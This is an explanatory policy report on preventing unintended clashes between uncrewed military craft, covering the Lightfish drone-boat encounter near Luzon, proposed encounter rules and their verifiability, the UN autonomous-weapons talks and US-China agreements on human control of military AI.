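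On 15 June 2026, a 12-foot solar-powered boat called a Lightfish met a Chinese guided-missile destroyer 73 miles northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The boat belonged to the Californian company Seasats, not the US Navy. It tracked the ship on radar from about ten nautical miles away and filmed it from as close as a few hundred metres. The destroyer changed course and its crew seemed to watch the boat, but nobody fired, according to Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*.

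The Lightfish is slow and weighs 305 pounds, which may have reassured the Chinese crew. A faster boat would have been more worrying. Ukraine has damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats, and four weeks after the Luzon encounter, American forces used drone boats in combat for the first time, attacking Iranian targets. Altman and Rogoway think warships may come to routinely sink drone boats that get too close, since this is less provocative than sinking a crewed ship.

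Under Seasats' own rules, its boats give way to any crewed vessel and obey the collision regulations where they can. The first rule doesn't apply when two uncrewed boats meet, so the collision regulations would have to determine which one turns.

### What researchers have proposed

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that the limits of machine learning could make inadvertent conflict more likely. One of their ideas was an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the one from 1972. Shugart's proposals are more detailed and also cover remotely piloted craft. They come in three stages:

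- The United States, preferably with allies, declares that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft.
- The United States and China make small changes to their memoranda so that both sides' uncrewed craft are covered.
- They negotiate new rules, including radio frequencies on which crews can reach uncrewed craft, standard signals, and a ban on blinding their navigation sensors.

The last stage would also include a way to announce that a craft is no longer under control, and zones where uncrewed craft must be unarmed. Shugart doubts that the two governments would agree on permanent zones, so he would let either one announce a zone when tension rises. He also wants both governments to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft.

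A minimum distance rule would give people time to decide. A drone boat at 40 knots covers about 20 metres a second, so if it starts 500 metres from a warship, the crew has less than 25 seconds. From five kilometres, they have about four minutes, which is enough to call it on an agreed frequency, turn away and see whether it follows.

A government that loses control of an autonomous craft could tell its rival, so that the rival doesn't mistake the malfunction for an attack. But a government could also send a false message to excuse a real attack. The message would be more believable if it invited the rival to destroy the craft, because an attacker would not want to lose its weapon. An owner might hesitate to make that offer if the craft were full of secret equipment, especially if the rival would rather capture it, as China did with a US Navy underwater drone in 2016.

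Under Shugart's plan, either side could suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time. This would make an agreement easier to sign, but a side might suspend the rules in a crisis, when they were most needed. Suspension would at least warn the other side's captains not to rely on the rules.

### Following the rules alone

Shugart tested his options with expert players in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based wargame. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, helped him develop it. In the scenario, set six years ahead, the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea. The United States and China both have large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines, some under remote control and others run by AI.

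The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refuses or breaks them. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably give up little, since it would program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would also put pressure on China. And even if Chinese craft behaved unpredictably, American craft would not add to the confusion.

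The comparison fits rules about distance well. A drone that stays away from other vessels has fewer close encounters whatever the other side does.

A passing rule helps only if the other side knows it and wants to avoid a collision. When two powered vessels meet head-on, the collision regulations tell both to turn right. They pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, but they may collide if one turns right and the other left. If the other boat turns at random, an American boat that always turns right is in danger half the time, the same as if it also turned at random. A captain who wants to push the American boat aside can even exploit the rule, because it makes the boat's turn predictable.

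If one side adopts rules alone, the benefit therefore seems to be mainly that its machines keep their distance and behave predictably towards rivals who are also trying to be careful. The exercise supports this through the judgement of informed people, but it did not measure how many clashes the rules prevented. Shugart also reports that the rules may do little in a full-blown crisis. Both sides might then want to use drones for risky moves they would not attempt with crewed craft.

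Few people have worked on the problem. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 for research on such measures. At a CNAS workshop on the subject, one participant thought the day's discussion had taken more working hours than everyone's earlier efforts combined, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

### What a rival can check

Rivals who distrust each other need rules whose observance they can see. CNAS lists what an outsider can and cannot check about an uncrewed craft. Applying those lists to the main proposals gives mixed results:

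| Proposed rule | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Keep a set distance | Yes, with radar |
| Show agreed lights and markings | Yes, by looking |
| Broadcast position | Yes, by comparing the broadcast with radar |
| Announce loss of control | The message, but not whether it is true |
| Stay unarmed in certain zones | Position yes, weapons only if they are visible |
| Signal whether software or a person is in control | The signal, but not whether it is true |
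| Do not fire when approached | Not in advance |
| Carry no nuclear weapons | No |

The facts that matter most for escalation are whether a drone is flying itself and what it will do when a ship comes too close, and a rival can't see either from outside. The rival could send a cheap drone towards it to test its reaction, but the owner could change the software the next day. Radar can confirm the position a boat broadcasts, but not who owns it, and navies also hire companies to run uncrewed boats for them.

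CNAS thinks agreements should concentrate on what rivals can verify, yet it also recommends the ban on nuclear weapons, which it lists as hard to verify. That ban may still be worth having as a statement of intent. For everyday encounters, however, a modest rule about distance is probably more useful than an ambitious one about autonomy, because each side can show that the other broke the distance rule.

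China may object to verification itself. CNAS reports that Chinese officials tend to think inspections favour the stronger side, and that they want trust before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. Rules on distance, lights and broadcasts have an advantage here because checking them requires no inspectors.

### Reasons for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons not to reveal how their weapons will react. An opponent who knows that an automatic gun fires at anything within two kilometres can wait just outside that range. An opponent with a copy of the gun's software could train its own software to beat it, as researchers trained a simulated robot to defeat one particular rival. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft just to record its reaction.

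Secrecy may also have a drawback, which CSIS measured in its randomised crisis games. The 29 players led a fictional country, Green, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was threatening an ally. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that Purple had some. Purple followed a script that became more aggressive over three rounds.

CSIS found that the missing information had no statistically significant effect on how players combined diplomacy with military pressure, how hard they pushed in the first round, which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But when Purple launched widespread conventional strikes in the third round, players who did not know its capabilities chose stronger conventional responses. They argued that a decisive blow would prevent something worse, while the better-informed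 players preferred limited strikes that left room to stop.

This single result is weak evidence. CSIS reported six main comparisons, counting the two rounds of nuclear-risk estimates separately. If none of them reflected a real difference and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The informed group also seems to have learned that the two countries were evenly matched, which may have reassured them more than the information itself did.

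Governments may also have a reason to keep secrets, because explaining how their AI works could show an enemy where to strike. In the game, players who knew about Purple's AI were more interested in attacking the systems that supported its decisions, partly to slow the crisis down, although this difference was not significant either.

Governments could reveal what a weapon will do without revealing how it works. A navy might announce that its automatic guns never fire at anything more than two kilometres away, but keep secret how they recognise a target. Approaching crews would know where they were safe. The navy would lose some surprise, and an opponent could wait just outside the range, so the navy would have to trust that two kilometres was enough to protect the ship.

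### The United Nations talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will instead work on "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

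The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft became weaker overnight on 20 to 21 November. At about 2 a.m., it still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold favours a treaty and calls the outcome a setback, while the conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward".

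The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no separate category for weapons that attack only machines. Its definition is close to the American one and covers weapons even when they are used only to destroy objects, so an automatic gun that shoots only at drones would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The draft leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types later, so governments could still make an exception for interceptors. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

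Several measures in the December draft resemble limits a careful commander might set. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to switch a weapon off in time. They should also attack only military objects. But a crewed fighter is a military object just as a drone is, so the military-object limit would still allow automatic weapons to attack the targets most likely to provoke retaliation.

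The draft also addresses a different danger. It aims to protect civilians and soldiers under international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. That law does not cover an uncrewed boat approaching a rival's destroyer in peacetime unless fighting begins. Even with a strong treaty along these lines, the two navies would still need an encounter agreement.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked more about military AI in 2026, after a long gap. Their last official AI dialogue had been in May 2024, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Later that year, the two governments agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and in September the White House announced that the talks would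 be held by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether the talks have taken place.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says the understanding covers "major" decisions and that neither side has explained how it will work.

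Whether the agreement applies to clashes between machines depends on which decisions it covers. If it covers every decision, an automatic gun that shoots down a drone could break the agreement unless switching the gun on beforehand counts as human involvement. If it covers only major decisions, most such clashes would fall outside it. In either case, neither government could check whether the other was complying.

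The September agreement also included a communication channel for AI incidents, which may be more practical. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they lack enforcement and verification. A call between capitals would be too slow to stop two machines already firing at each other. But it could let one side warn the other before a clash that it had lost control of a drone, or explain afterwards that a shot was a mistake. Belarus's warning to Lithuania about a stray drone shows such contact is possible even between governments on poor terms.

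The channel helps only if someone answers. Shugart writes that Chinese officials seem to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour rather than a way to manage crises. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down an uncrewed Chinese balloon.
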